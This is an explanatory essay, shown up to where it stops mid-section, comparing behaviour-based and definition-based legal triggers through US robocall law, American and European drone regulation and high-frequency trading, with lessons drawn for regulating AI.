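# Rules triggered by behaviour and rules triggered by definition: drones, high-frequency trading, automated vehicles and AI

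## Five ways to decide what a rule covers

A rule's trigger is the fact that brings a person, product or act under it. A behaviour-based rule, or conduct rule, applies because of what a system or its operator does, whatever the system consists of. A speed limit, for example, applies to anyone who drives too fast, in any vehicle. A definition-first rule applies because something falls within a legal description. Riders need a motorcycle licence, for example, because their machine fits the legal description of a motorcycle.

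The choice of trigger matters more when the technology keeps changing. Regulators have had to act on drones (aircraft with no pilot on board), high-frequency trading (computers that buy and sell securities in fractions of a second) and automated vehicles, sometimes before they could define them. Lawmakers working on artificial intelligence mostly started with definitions and numerical thresholds instead. The record on the older technologies provides some evidence about which kind of trigger keeps working as systems change.

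### The facts a trigger can rest on

The split between conduct and definition is a little too coarse, because a legal description can refer to several kinds of fact. Five kinds cover most rules.

- How a thing is built. The proposed GUARD Act of 2026, a US bill on the security risks of robots, covers machines that move on "2 or 4 articulated limbs". A six-legged robot falls outside it, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out in *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*.
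- What it can do. US telephone law restricts calls from dialling equipment that has the "capacity" to handle telephone numbers in a certain way.
- What people use it for. A business that wants to play an automated voice message to someone's phone needs that person's consent, and if the message advertises something, the consent must be in writing.
- How it behaves. A European test classes a firm as a high-frequency trader by the number of messages it sends per second, which makes it a behavioural definition: a legal category in which measured behaviour settles who belongs.
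- What has happened. One provision of US telephone law lets people sue once they have received more than one unlawful call within 12 months, as Orrick's *Seventh Circuit holds texts are not ‘telephone calls’* (2026) explains. When an event such as a crash starts a duty, for instance to file a report, the event is an incident trigger.

Many triggers are proxies, meaning something easy to measure that stands in for the thing the rule is concerned with. The GUARD Act's sponsors worry about robots that leak data or let strangers control them remotely. Legs are easy to count, but a six-legged robot can leak data as well as a four-legged one, so the bill is under-inclusive, missing some of the machines it was meant to cover. An over-inclusive rule covers things its drafters never had in mind. *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (Kominers, 2019) gives the example of an American computer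 law whose phrase "federal interest computers" came to cover refrigerators after manufacturers put chips into appliances, though nobody had redrafted the law to include them.

Triggers also differ in timing. An ex ante rule, such as a permit requirement, applies before harm occurs, while an ex post rule, such as liability for damages, applies afterwards. Regulators can check how a machine is built, or what it can do, before anyone switches it on. A rule triggered by an incident applies only after one has happened, though the resulting report may prevent the next one. Conduct rules fall between the two, because the prohibition exists in advance but the penalty usually comes later.

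### Verbs, not nouns

Stanford legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley make the case for conduct rules in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020). They argue that nobody, experts included, has produced a decent definition of robots or AI, and that there may be no right definition. The category has many members and they change fast, so a careful definition soon becomes too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. California's law on social media bots defines "bot" so broadly that owning a smartphone might make a person one. US car safety standards are too narrow because their drafters assumed that only humans drive. Technology Academics Policy's *Mark Lemley Proposes We Embrace The Ineffable Nature of AI* (2019) adds that a definition of AI written a decade earlier would have left out neural networks, the systems trained on data that now dominate the field.

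Casey and Lemley draw three recommendations from this, in order of preference. First, lawmakers should regulate behaviour wherever they can, or "regulate verbs, not nouns". Second, where a law must distinguish robots from other things, someone should decide case by case. They call this approach Turing's Razor, after the computer scientist Alan Turing, whose test judged a machine by its replies rather than its makeup. They offer six functional criteria for these decisions and think judges are better placed than legislators to apply them. Third, if a written definition is unavoidable, it should be short-lived and provisional, so regulators should write it, since they can revise rules more easily than legislatures can revise statutes. The legal researcher Jonas Schuett has made a related case against using the term "artificial intelligence" to set a law's scope.

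The main objection to rules about conduct is that someone must still interpret their terms. To apply "Do not call people with an automated voice", someone has to decide what counts as a call and what counts as a voice, and those words can become as outdated as "robot". A second objection concerns fairness. An engineer can check a product against a definition before selling it, but under a standard that judges apply case by case, she may learn what was forbidden only after she has done it. The strength of this second objection depends on whether definitions give better warning, which can be looked up.

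### Five tests, and a law that allows a comparison

Five tests show whether a trigger held up over time:

1. Did the rule cover new versions of the technology without amendment?
2. How often did lawmakers or regulators amend it, and how late?
3. Could people escape it by relabelling or redesigning what they did?
4. Did it survive in court?
5. Did it act before harm occurred?

A regulator who updates a definition every year is following Casey and Lemley's advice, so a long delay counts against a trigger more than a long list of amendments does. When a redesign removes the danger, the rule is working as intended. A rule can survive a court challenge and still end up covering almost nothing.

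The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 is a good way to test these approaches because Congress put a definition-first rule and a conduct rule in one sentence. Except in emergencies or with the recipient's prior consent, the Act bans calls to mobile phones "using any automatic telephone dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice". The dialing-system rule depends on the caller's equipment, and the voice rule depends on what the caller plays. Congress enacted both rules together, with the same exceptions and the same remedy, a private lawsuit worth at least $500 per violation. If one aged better than the other, the most likely reason is the wording of its trigger.

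### The autodialer definition

Congress defined an automatic telephone dialing system, or autodialer, as equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. The definition depends on what the equipment can do, but ties that capacity to one component, the number generator. This made sense in 1991 because telemarketers' machines dialled numbers at random or in sequence, which could ring emergency lines or tie up every line in an office.

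Companies then moved to dialling from stored lists of customers. Noah Duguid kept receiving texts from Facebook about logins to an account linked to his number, although he had never had a Facebook account. He sued, and the courts had to decide whether the phrase about the number generator applied to "store" as well as to "produce". If it applied only to "produce", any device that stored numbers and dialled them automatically, including Facebook's, was an autodialer. The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, took that view. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without a dissent.

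The justices relied mainly on ordinary sentence structure, but they also pointed out that Duguid's reading would cover "virtually all modern cell phones". Duguid's lawyers answered that the narrow reading tied the law to a "senescent technology", one soon to be obsolete. The Court replied that this might be true, but that it could not rewrite the Act to update it. The choice was between a definition that covered every smartphone owner and one that missed most modern mass texting. Amanda Shanor, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, describes the technology still covered as obsolescent.

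Since then, callers have been able to avoid the rule easily. In January 2026 a federal court in California held that a click-to-dial system, in which an employee clicks to place each call, was not an autodialer. TCPAWorld's *NICE WIN!* (2026), a post on a blog by lawyers who defend such cases, warns against reading too much into the result, since the plaintiff had no lawyer and no expert examined the system. Congress amended other parts of the Act in 2019 but left this definition unchanged. The definition also gave little warning of what the law forbade, since an appeals court and the Supreme Court read it in opposite ways thirty years after Congress wrote it.

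### The voice rule and AI

Congress never defined "artificial" or "prerecorded voice" in the Act. In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast services in the United States, opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls and suggested that the Act already covered voice cloning. Two months later, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden told them to "save" their votes and skip the state's primary. On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that AI voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them", so callers who use them need consent. No commenter opposed that conclusion, and the ruling took effect immediately.

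So a rule from 1991 covered voice cloning 33 years later with no amendment and no definition of AI. This seems to be because "artificial voice" describes what the person answering hears, not the technology that produces it, so speech synthesisers, recordings and neural networks all qualify. The Supreme Court had noted this contrast with the autodialer rule in a footnote to *Duguid*, which says the Act prohibits such calls "irrespective of the type of technology used". Courts have also treated the autodialer and artificial-voice parts of the sentence separately. When a New Jersey defendant argued in 2026 that there could be no claim without an autodialer, the judge suggested otherwise, according to TCPAWorld's *NO ROBOTS, NO MERCY* (2026).

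The question of definition returned when the FCC wanted to do more. Later in 2024 the agency issued a proposed rule under the same title, which would require callers to disclose that a call uses AI, and it asked the public how to define an "AI-generated call". A duty that applies to AI voices but not to recordings must distinguish the two, and the 1991 wording does not. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* describes similar disclosure duties proposed by members of Congress, along with a bill to add AI-generated messages to the statute.

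### What the courts have done since

The FCC's 2024 AI-voice ruling no longer binds trial courts. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a dispute about advertising faxes. The justices held, by six votes to three, that district courts must interpret a statute for themselves and owe the agency's reading only "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) lists the AI-voice ruling among the FCC orders now open to challenge.

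Its conclusion will probably hold anyway, because it depends little on the agency's authority. The Ninth Circuit had already said in passing, in a 2023 case about silent text messages, that an artificial voice includes "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) advises companies that they still need consent, even though lawyers who defend telemarketers have an incentive to look for a way round that requirement. *McLaughlin* is a bigger problem for Casey and Lemley's third recommendation. A short-lived definition from a regulator is worth less if each trial judge may replace it, unless the legislature has expressly empowered the regulator to define the term.

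The nouns have caused more trouble. The law firm Troutman (2025) reported that two federal district courts reached opposite conclusions about text messages on the same day, shortly after *McLaughlin*. The National Law Review describes a case in which an Ohio court asked what a telephone could do in 1991, answered that it could reproduce sound, and concluded that a text is not a "telephone call". In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for part of the Midwest, likewise kept texts out of the provision on repeated calls. The Ninth Circuit still counts a text as a call under the sentence that contains the voice rule. The objectors' point about warning has force here, because a company that sends the same text nationwide faces different law in different places. The Ohio court's method would not obviously protect an AI caller, however, since machines could already produce synthetic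 speech in 1991.

The word "voice" also limits what the Act covers. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Court Finds Text Messages from a Chatbot Do Not Constitute a Prerecorded or Artificial Voice* (2022) reports that a court dismissed a claim over a chatbot's texts that year, rejecting the argument that a program built to seem human in conversation has a voice in the metaphorical sense. Callers gained a more useful way around the Act in January 2026, when the Ninth Circuit decided *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026). The committee had texted an Arizona man a video of Ivanka Trump, which played only if he tapped it. Two of the three judges held that the Act limits artificial voices only as a way to begin a call. On their reasoning, a live person may open a call and then ask the recipient to listen to a recording, and the same appears to hold if an AI voice takes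 over instead. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the majority had in effect written the word "begin" into the statute.

The voice rule has a mixed record on acting before harm. Callers must get consent before they call, but enforcement can be slow. In 2023, the FCC imposed a penalty of $5,134,000 for a 2020 robocall scheme meant to suppress votes. The New Hampshire calls went out two months after the agency had said publicly that the rule appeared to cover cloned voices.

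A regulator can also exempt a chosen group from a rule with a good trigger. In October, Swenson (2026) reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that the FCC had invited comment on a petition from the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, for a waiver. The waiver would let political groups use artificial or prerecorded voices in unsolicited calls to mobile phones. The Club for Growth argues that the current rules are outdated and restrict free speech. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group in Washington, warned that campaigns would use the waiver to deceive voters.

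## Drones, 1981–2026: rules about the flight more than the machine

American drone law, like the robocall Act, combines a legal definition with rules about conduct, but in drone law the conduct rules depend on the definition. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, can tell people how to fly only if what they are flying counts as an "aircraft". For decades nobody needed to settle whether model aeroplanes counted, because the FAA gave hobbyists advice instead of orders.

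In a short 1981 circular, *Model Aircraft Operating Standards*, the FAA asked hobbyists to stay below 400 feet, pick a site well away from populated areas, tell the airport if they flew within three miles of it, and give way to full-size aircraft. Compliance was voluntary, and the circular did not define "model aircraft".

Business use made the question harder to avoid. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007), a policy notice, counted about 155 designs under development in the United States and gave a weight range for unmanned aircraft of four ounces to more than 25,600 pounds. The agency sorted drones by use, because no description of the machine would have divided that range sensibly. Public bodies needed a certificate of waiver or authorisation, and the FAA had issued more than 50 of these in two years. Hobbyists could rely on the 1981 circular.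 Everyone else needed an airworthiness certificate, as for any other aircraft. The only kind available was experimental, of which the FAA had issued five, and it did not allow flying for pay.

Some companies had been flying under the hobbyists' circular, and the notice barred them from doing so. In effect, nobody could lawfully sell a drone photograph, however carefully they flew. The agency promised to study a new category for craft small and slow enough to be safe within the operator's sight, but took more than nine years to produce one. A committee order from the FAA (2008) listed the need to "clarify the definition of model aircraft" among the remaining tasks.

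### The Pirker case

On 17 October 2011 Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, flew a remote-controlled wing called a Ritewing Zephyr around the University of Virginia to take pictures of the campus and medical centre for a paying client. The FAA alleged that he flew as low as 10 feet and as high as 1,500, through a tunnel with cars in it, under a crane, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on a pavement, who had to dodge. In June 2013 it ordered him to pay $10,000.

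The agency charged Pirker under a conduct rule that long predates consumer drones, not with flying for money. The rule forbids anyone to operate an aircraft "in a careless or reckless manner" that endangers life or property. Pirker argued that it did not apply to him because the Zephyr was a model aircraft, which did not count as an aircraft.

An administrative law judge agreed in March 2014 and dismissed the case. According to Jones Day's *Administrator v. Pirker* (2014), he relied on FAA policy statements and internal memoranda, which had long treated model aircraft separately, and concluded that no enforceable rule had applied to the flight. He added that under the FAA's reading, anyone who threw a paper plane would be operating an aircraft.

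The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and also hears appeals over FAA penalties, reversed him that November. Its opinion, *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), relied on the breadth of the statute, which defines an aircraft as "any contrivance invented, used, or designed to navigate, or fly in ...". The wording has no exception for models or machines without a pilot on board. The version Congress passed in 1958 also included contrivances "now known or hereafter invented". The Board called the definitions "as broad as they are clear" and sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had been reckless.

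That hearing never took place. In January 2015 Pirker settled for $1,100 and admitted nothing, as AIN's *Pirker, FAA Settle Penalty for Alleged Unsafe Drone Operation* (2015) reported. He said in a statement that he settled partly because of the time further proceedings and appeals would take, and partly because the FAA had begun to rely on a statute that Congress passed after his flight, which made the case less useful as a precedent.

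The first FAA fine for unsafe drone flying therefore depended on whether a drone was an "aircraft", and the Board held that it was. "Aircraft" has aged better than "autodialer" because it names a function, flight, rather than a component. Still, the judge's paper plane example is a fair objection, since a definition this wide covers toys. The Board answered that the FAA could decline to prosecute, grant exemptions, or write separate rules, as it had for kites and unmanned balloons. That gives the agency a lot of discretion, and a hobbyist reading the statute could not have told which toys the agency cared about.

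### Hobby or business

Congress had meanwhile defined a narrower category in the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012. A "model aircraft" was an unmanned aircraft capable of sustained flight, flown within the operator's sight, and flown "for hobby or recreational purposes". The FAA could not make new rules for such an aircraft if the operator flew strictly for recreation, followed the safety guidelines of a nationwide hobby organisation, kept the aircraft to 55 pounds or less, gave way to manned aircraft, and notified any airport within five miles.

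Most of these conditions concern how a person flies, and the trouble came from the one about why. The FAA's *Interpretation of the Special Rule for Model Aircraft* (2014) includes a table that sorts flights into hobby and not hobby:

| Hobby or recreation | Not hobby or recreation |
|---|---|
| Photographing for personal use | An estate agent photographing a house for its sales listing |
| Moving a box from point to point, unpaid | Delivering packages for a fee |
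| Checking whether crops grown for pleasure need water | Checking whether a commercial farm's crops need water |

The drone, the height and the danger to anyone below could be the same across each row. The FAA had to close loopholes, explaining in a footnote that a shop offering free drone delivery with a purchase was still flying for business. It also interpreted "within visual line of sight" strictly, requiring operators to see the drone with their own eyes, with glasses or contact lenses if needed. Goggles showing the view from the drone's camera did not qualify, although at least one hobby organisation allowed them.

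In December 2015 the FAA required owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register for $5 or face penalties of up to three years in prison. John Taylor, a hobbyist near Washington, sued and argued the case himself. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the rule as it applied to model aircraft because Congress had forbidden the agency to issue "any rule or regulation" about them. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," wrote Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who accepted that registration might well improve safety but held that this did not make the rule lawful.

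Congress restored registration within seven months, in a defence act signed on 12 December 2017 (Roberson, 2017). Taylor returned to court to challenge the FAA's broader drone rule and lost. In *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018), the D.C. Circuit held that a hobbyist who did not meet all five conditions fell under the ordinary drone rules. It also accepted the agency's reason for regulating hobbyists, that a flight with the same characteristics is no safer when the pilot is flying for fun.

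In October 2018 Congress repealed the 2012 provision. Its replacement, the U.S. Code's *Exception for limited recreational operations of unmanned aircraft*, keeps an easier route for recreational flyers, but they must now register, pass a safety test, get permission near airports and normally stay below 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace. The FAA may also write general rules that apply to them. A separate provision, which Congress amended in 2021 and 2024, counts a university's research flights as "recreational", a sensible result for universities that stretches the word beyond its ordinary meaning.

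### Part 107: limits on the flight

In June 2016, the FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* created Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, the category the agency had promised in 2007. The drone must weigh less than 55 pounds. The pilot must pass a knowledge test, stay within 400 feet of the ground (or of a structure), fly no faster than 100 miles per hour, keep the drone in sight, fly one drone at a time and give way to all other aircraft. The original rule also limited flights to daylight and twilight and barred them over bystanders. Of these rules, only the weight limit describes the machine, and Part 107 requires no airworthiness certificate. The agency wrote a separate part because, as the Taylor judgment recounts, the existing rules did "not differentiate between manned and unmanned aircraft" and could have burdened small operators needlessly.

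The FAA can waive most of the limits on flight, with conditions, if an operator describes the flight and shows that it will be safe by other means. It cannot waive the weight limit, because a heavier drone is outside Part 107 altogether. Waivers have also let the agency test its rules. By the end of 2017 it had granted more than a thousand for night flight and, according to its 2019 proposal to relax the night limit, had received no reports of accidents under them. Since 2021 pilots have been able to fly at night without a waiver if they have the training and the drone carries a bright enough light.

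The same 2021 amendment allowed flights over people, and the FAA tried to regulate the harm directly. A drone of 0.55 pounds or less may fly over people if its propellers cannot cut skin. A heavier one qualifies for Category 2 if hitting someone would injure them less than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy, about 15 joules. The limit for Category 3 is 25 foot-pounds, about 34 joules, and those drones may not fly over open-air crowds. Category 4 drones need an airworthiness certificate.

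A 900-gram drone that falls only five metres reaches about 10 metres per second and carries 45 joules (half of 0.9 kilograms times 10 squared). If it were rigid and transferred all that energy on impact, it would exceed both limits. It can still pass if it crumples, breaks apart or opens a parachute, because the FAA measures the injury and lets the designer reduce it in any way that works.

Because the trigger is so close to the harm, someone has to test drones against it, whereas a weight limit can be checked with a scale. AgEagle, a drone manufacturer, announced the first Category 3 approval, for its eBee X mapping drone, in October 2022, about a year and a half after the rule took effect.

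### When nobody is watching

The line-of-sight rule requires the pilot to see where the drone is and which way it is heading, notice other aircraft, and see who is underneath. In 2016 a person on the ground was the obvious way to do all this. By the early 2020s software could hold a route, and cameras, radio receivers and radar could do some of the watching. Part 107 covers autonomous drones without amendment, because it lets a drone fly itself if a pilot can see it and intervene. But that condition removes most of the reason for having autonomous drones, since each one still needs a person within view.

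A crew that must keep its drone in sight has to follow it along a power line, and Southern Company, an American electricity utility, has 29,000 miles of transmission lines, according to NBAA (2025), the business aviation association. Delivery companies face a further obstacle, because the FAA will not waive the line-of-sight rule for someone carrying other people's goods for pay, and Part 107 excludes air carriers, as the text in Rupprecht Law's *§ 107.1 Applicability* shows. A company that wants to deliver parcels over long distances must be certified as an air carrier and then seek exemptions from rules that assume a crew on board.

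The rule does address a real danger. In September 2017 a hobbyist's drone struck a US Army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island. The helicopter landed safely. The NTSB found that the hobbyist had deliberately flown the drone about two and a half miles away, out of his sight, and so could not see and avoid the helicopter. In January 2025 a drone hit a firefighting plane over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles after its pilot had sent it more than a mile away and lost sight of it. Both pilots broke the line-of-sight rule. These cases support a ban on flights where neither the pilot nor the drone can detect other aircraft, but they are much weaker evidence against a drone that can detect a helicopter for itself. The rule uses whether the pilot can see the drone as a proxy for whether it will avoid other aircraft and people, and that proxy has been getting less accurate.

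### Part 108

A committee the FAA set up in 2021 made more than 70 recommendations in March 2022, NBAA notes. A draft proposal on flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) reached the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews major rules, in late 2024. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* says OIRA did not release the draft before President Biden left office and returned it to the FAA. Congress had wanted a proposal by September 2024. The FAA published one on 7 August 2025, after President Trump demanded it in an executive order.

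The proposed Part 108 would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying below 400 feet. Operators would need a permit for smaller fleets and lower-risk work, or a certificate for larger or riskier operations. Certificate holders would be subject to closer FAA oversight and would need a formal safety management system. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* lists the uses the FAA had in mind, including package delivery, agriculture, surveying and recreation. Manufacturers would declare that a design meets accepted industry standards, rather than go through the full certification that airliners undergo.

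Two features replace the watching pilot. Five categories of population density on the ground determine where a drone may fly, and permit holders would have to keep to the less crowded ones. Responsibility also shifts to the company. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls this a "corporate responsibility model", in which the organisation answers for training, records, fitness for duty and cybersecurity. That suits drones that fly themselves while one employee supervises several.

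The main dispute has been over the proposal's change to what triggers the duty to give way. Under Part 107 a drone yields to everyone. Under the proposal a manned aircraft would in some circumstances have to yield to a Part 108 drone if it was not broadcasting its position through an ADS-B Out transmitter or a similar device. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, lists the exceptions, which include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, aircraft in the busier classes of controlled airspace, and flights over the most densely populated areas. The law firm Crowell & Moring, quoted by the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, describes the proposed rule as a "presumptive right-of-way" for drones.

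The main issue is whether drones and small planes can detect each other. A drone can pick up a broadcast signal cheaply, but it has difficulty detecting a small plane without a transmitter. The pilot of that plane, in turn, is unlikely to spot a drone in time to yield. The FAA received nearly 3,100 comments, more than half of them about right of way, according to *Part 108*, an account by the drone-software company AirData. The agency reopened comments on the issue for two weeks in January 2026. A later report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in FAA planning for communication and collision avoidance between manned and unmanned aircraft, Ryan writes.

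DLA Piper (2025) expected the executive order's timetable to require a final rule by about March or April 2026, and doubted that the FAA would meet it. The final rule went to OIRA on 10 July. Harrison (2026), speaking for the helicopter industry in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, asked whether the rule would preserve an equivalent level of safety for everyone already flying at low altitude. On 3 December 2026, four days before Congress's deadline, the rule was still under review and its text was not public.

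### Europe's risk categories

The European Union replaced its members' national drone rules with a single scheme, Implementing Regulation 2019/947, which has applied since the end of 2020. The regulation sorts flights into three categories by risk. It makes no general distinction between hobby and business, so an estate agent and a hobbyist who photograph the same house from the same height face the same rules.

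Flights in the open category need no advance permission. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay in sight and below 120 metres, keep clear of crowds, and drop nothing. A flight outside any of these limits normally falls into the specific category, where the operator usually needs authorisation from the national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment. The certified category covers flights as dangerous as ordinary aviation, such as carrying passengers or flying large drones over crowds, and has similar requirements.

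The boundary between the categories depends mostly on the flight, but some rules still depend on the machine. Within the open category, how close a pilot may fly to people depends partly on the drone's weight and on a class label that the manufacturer applies.

Operators in the specific category usually assess risk with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the method, and version 2.5 dates from 2024. An inspection drone two metres across, with a top speed of 20 metres per second, might fly two routes at 100 metres, out of its pilot's sight. The first crosses farmland and villages with at most 400 people per square kilometre, and the second crosses a suburb with 3,000.

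The operator first assesses ground risk, using a table that combines the drone's size and speed with the population density. The table gives a class of 5 for the farmland and 6 for the suburb. Each extra point means roughly ten times as many people at risk in a crash. The operator can subtract one point if most people below are indoors and another if the drone has a good enough parachute, which together would lower the classes to 3 and 4.

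Air risk is rated next, from a to d, by how likely the drone is to meet a manned aircraft. Low flight in uncontrolled airspace rates b over countryside and c over a town. A drone flown out of sight needs a way to avoid other aircraft that removes at least a third of the collision risk in class b and at least two thirds in class c. A second table combines the ground and air risk classes into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI.

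| | Farmland route | Suburban route |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | 400 | 3,000 |
| Initial ground risk class | 5 | 6 |
| After shelter and parachute | 3 | 4 |
| Air risk class | b | c |
| Assurance level (SAIL) | II | IV |

Level II corresponds to about one loss of control per 100 flight hours and level IV to about one per 10,000. To demonstrate these rates with 95% confidence using test flights alone, an operator would need around 300 failure-free hours for level II and 30,000 for level IV. In practice, operators combine tests with evidence about design, training and maintenance, and at level IV the EU's aviation safety agency also examines the drone's design. Choosing a different route therefore gives the owner a far heavier burden of proof for the same drone, with the same parachute and software.

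The method aims for about one death on the ground per million flight hours, which allows a rough check of the numbers. If a crash of this drone endangers 65 square metres, it would strike 0.026 people on average at a density of 400 people per square kilometre. Shelter and the parachute each cut that about tenfold, together bringing it to 0.00026. At one loss of control per 100 hours, this gives 2.6 deaths per million hours, close to the target given that each step is an order of magnitude. On the suburban route, ground risk alone would call for only level III, but the busier air raises it to IV.

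SORA's weak points are its inputs. Population maps are better at showing where people live than where they are at noon on a Saturday, and authorities have to judge whether a parachute justifies taking a point off the risk score. But an operator can work through the published tables before buying a drone, which partly answers the complaint that flexible standards give people no advance notice of what is required.

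### How the drone triggers aged

The term "aircraft", in wording from 1958, covered new versions of drones more easily than any other term in drone law. But applying it literally put camera drones under rules written for airliners, which left most commercial operators with no practical way to fly lawfully from 2007 to 2016. Part 107 then set limits suited to drones. Those limits now also cover drones that steer themselves, though such drones could safely do more than the limits allow.

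The hobby definition held up worst. Congress overrode part of it after five years and repealed it after six, and has twice revised the provision that classes research as recreation. Part 107 has needed one large revision, in 2021, but its line-of-sight limit shows that a rule about conduct can also become outdated when it specifies who must watch the aircraft. The FAA's committee on the problem met in 2021, and the replacement was still unpublished more than five years later. European authorities revised the SORA tables without changing the three categories, because the tables are in guidance rather than in the regulation itself.

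People have sought ways around the weight limits and the hobby test, with different effects. In 2019 DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, released a 249-gram model, just under the 250 grams at which American hobbyists must register. This avoids the rule, but the public gains something because a lighter drone does less damage. Calling paid photography a hobby has no such safety benefit. In court, the FAA lost its registration rule because of the hobby category, while the statutory word "aircraft" survived on appeal and Part 107 survived Taylor's challenge intact.

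Part 107 sets its limits before any harm occurs, but most pilots take off without anyone checking, and the drone pilot in the Black Hawk collision ignored them. The FAA applied the ban on reckless flying later still, issuing its order against Pirker 20 months after the flight. SORA applies earliest, since the operator must assess the risk and usually wait for an authority's answer before take-off. This also delays operators whose flights would have harmed nobody.

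## High-frequency trading in the United States, 2010–2026: rules without a definition

The FAA could not penalise drone pilots until it had established that drones were aircraft. American financial regulators already had authority over exchanges, brokers and the orders they receive, whether a person or a computer sends them, so they could write rules for high-frequency trading without first defining it.

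A stock exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell, called an order book. Each offer is an order, which the trader can cancel until someone accepts it. One common business is to keep offering to buy at $10.00 and sell at $10.01, which earns a cent a share whenever both offers are accepted. Many exchanges add a small rebate for posting such offers. The trader risks buying just before the price drops to $9.95, and so cancels and replaces the offers whenever other prices move. In a January release asking for public comment, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010), which regulates American stock markets, wrote that firms trading this way may cancel 90% or more of their orders, often within a second.

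A trading firm that is too slow to cancel an outdated offer can be caught trading at the old price. Exchanges therefore rent out space in their data centres, so that trading firms can put their computers beside the machine that matches buyers with sellers. This service, called co-location, saves millionths of a second. Trading also sped up for ordinary investors, as the New York Stock Exchange's average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009.

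### Five characteristics and no definition

Most estimates in 2010 gave high-frequency trading half or more of all share trading in the United States. They varied widely, partly because nobody had agreed on what to count. The SEC listed five characteristics that people often attributed to the firms involved:

1. very fast and sophisticated programs for creating and sending orders;
2. co-location and the exchanges' own data feeds;
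3. very short periods between buying and selling;
4. many orders cancelled soon after the firm sent them;
5. few or no holdings left at the end of the day.

The agency then declined to "attempt any single, precise definition". It explained that one firm might run several strategies, only some of which involved many trades. Some strategies that worried people did not need many trades, and others might be good for long-term investors. A category based on the number of trades would have included helpful trading and missed some harmful trading.

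The SEC asked about strategies and tools instead. It singled out order anticipation, in which a firm works out that a large investor is buying, buys first, and sells to that investor at a higher price. It also singled out momentum ignition, in which a firm sends and cancels a burst of orders to fool other traders' programs into starting a price move. Traders had anticipated each other's orders long before computers, and manipulation was already illegal, so the agency wanted to know whether speed had made either problem worse.

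The SEC also asked whether to restrict co-location. It recognised that if exchanges stopped renting out space, firms could rent rooms nearby from landlords outside its authority.

### The Flash Crash

Less than four months later, on 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. The official investigators did not name the company, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* identifies it as Waddell & Reed Financial, based on widespread press reports.

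The company's program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, it would sell 900. If they passed the same contracts back and forth until the minute's volume reached 20,000, it would sell 1,800, although no new buyer had appeared.

High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By 2:45:28 buyers had standing offers for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of that morning's level. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Trouble in individual shares and funds lasted longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00 investors made more than 20,000 trades, across more than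 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

To study the high-frequency firms, researchers first had to find them, because nothing in the trading records labelled them. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, had every E-mini trade over four days, from more than 15,000 accounts. They sorted the accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash. An account qualified as an intermediary if it met three conditions:

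- It traded at least 10 contracts on one of the days.
- Its net position at the close averaged no more than 5% of its trading volume.
- Its holdings from minute to minute typically stayed within 0.5% of its volume from that closing position.

An account trading 10,000 contracts a day therefore had to end the day with a position within about 500 contracts of where it began, and it usually stayed within about 50 contracts of its closing position. Kirilenko and colleagues called the 16 busiest of these accounts High Frequency Traders. On an average day, 15 of them were active, and they accounted for 34% of all trading.

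These accounts traded on 6 May much as they had before. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Just before the pause, as the price fell further, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier.

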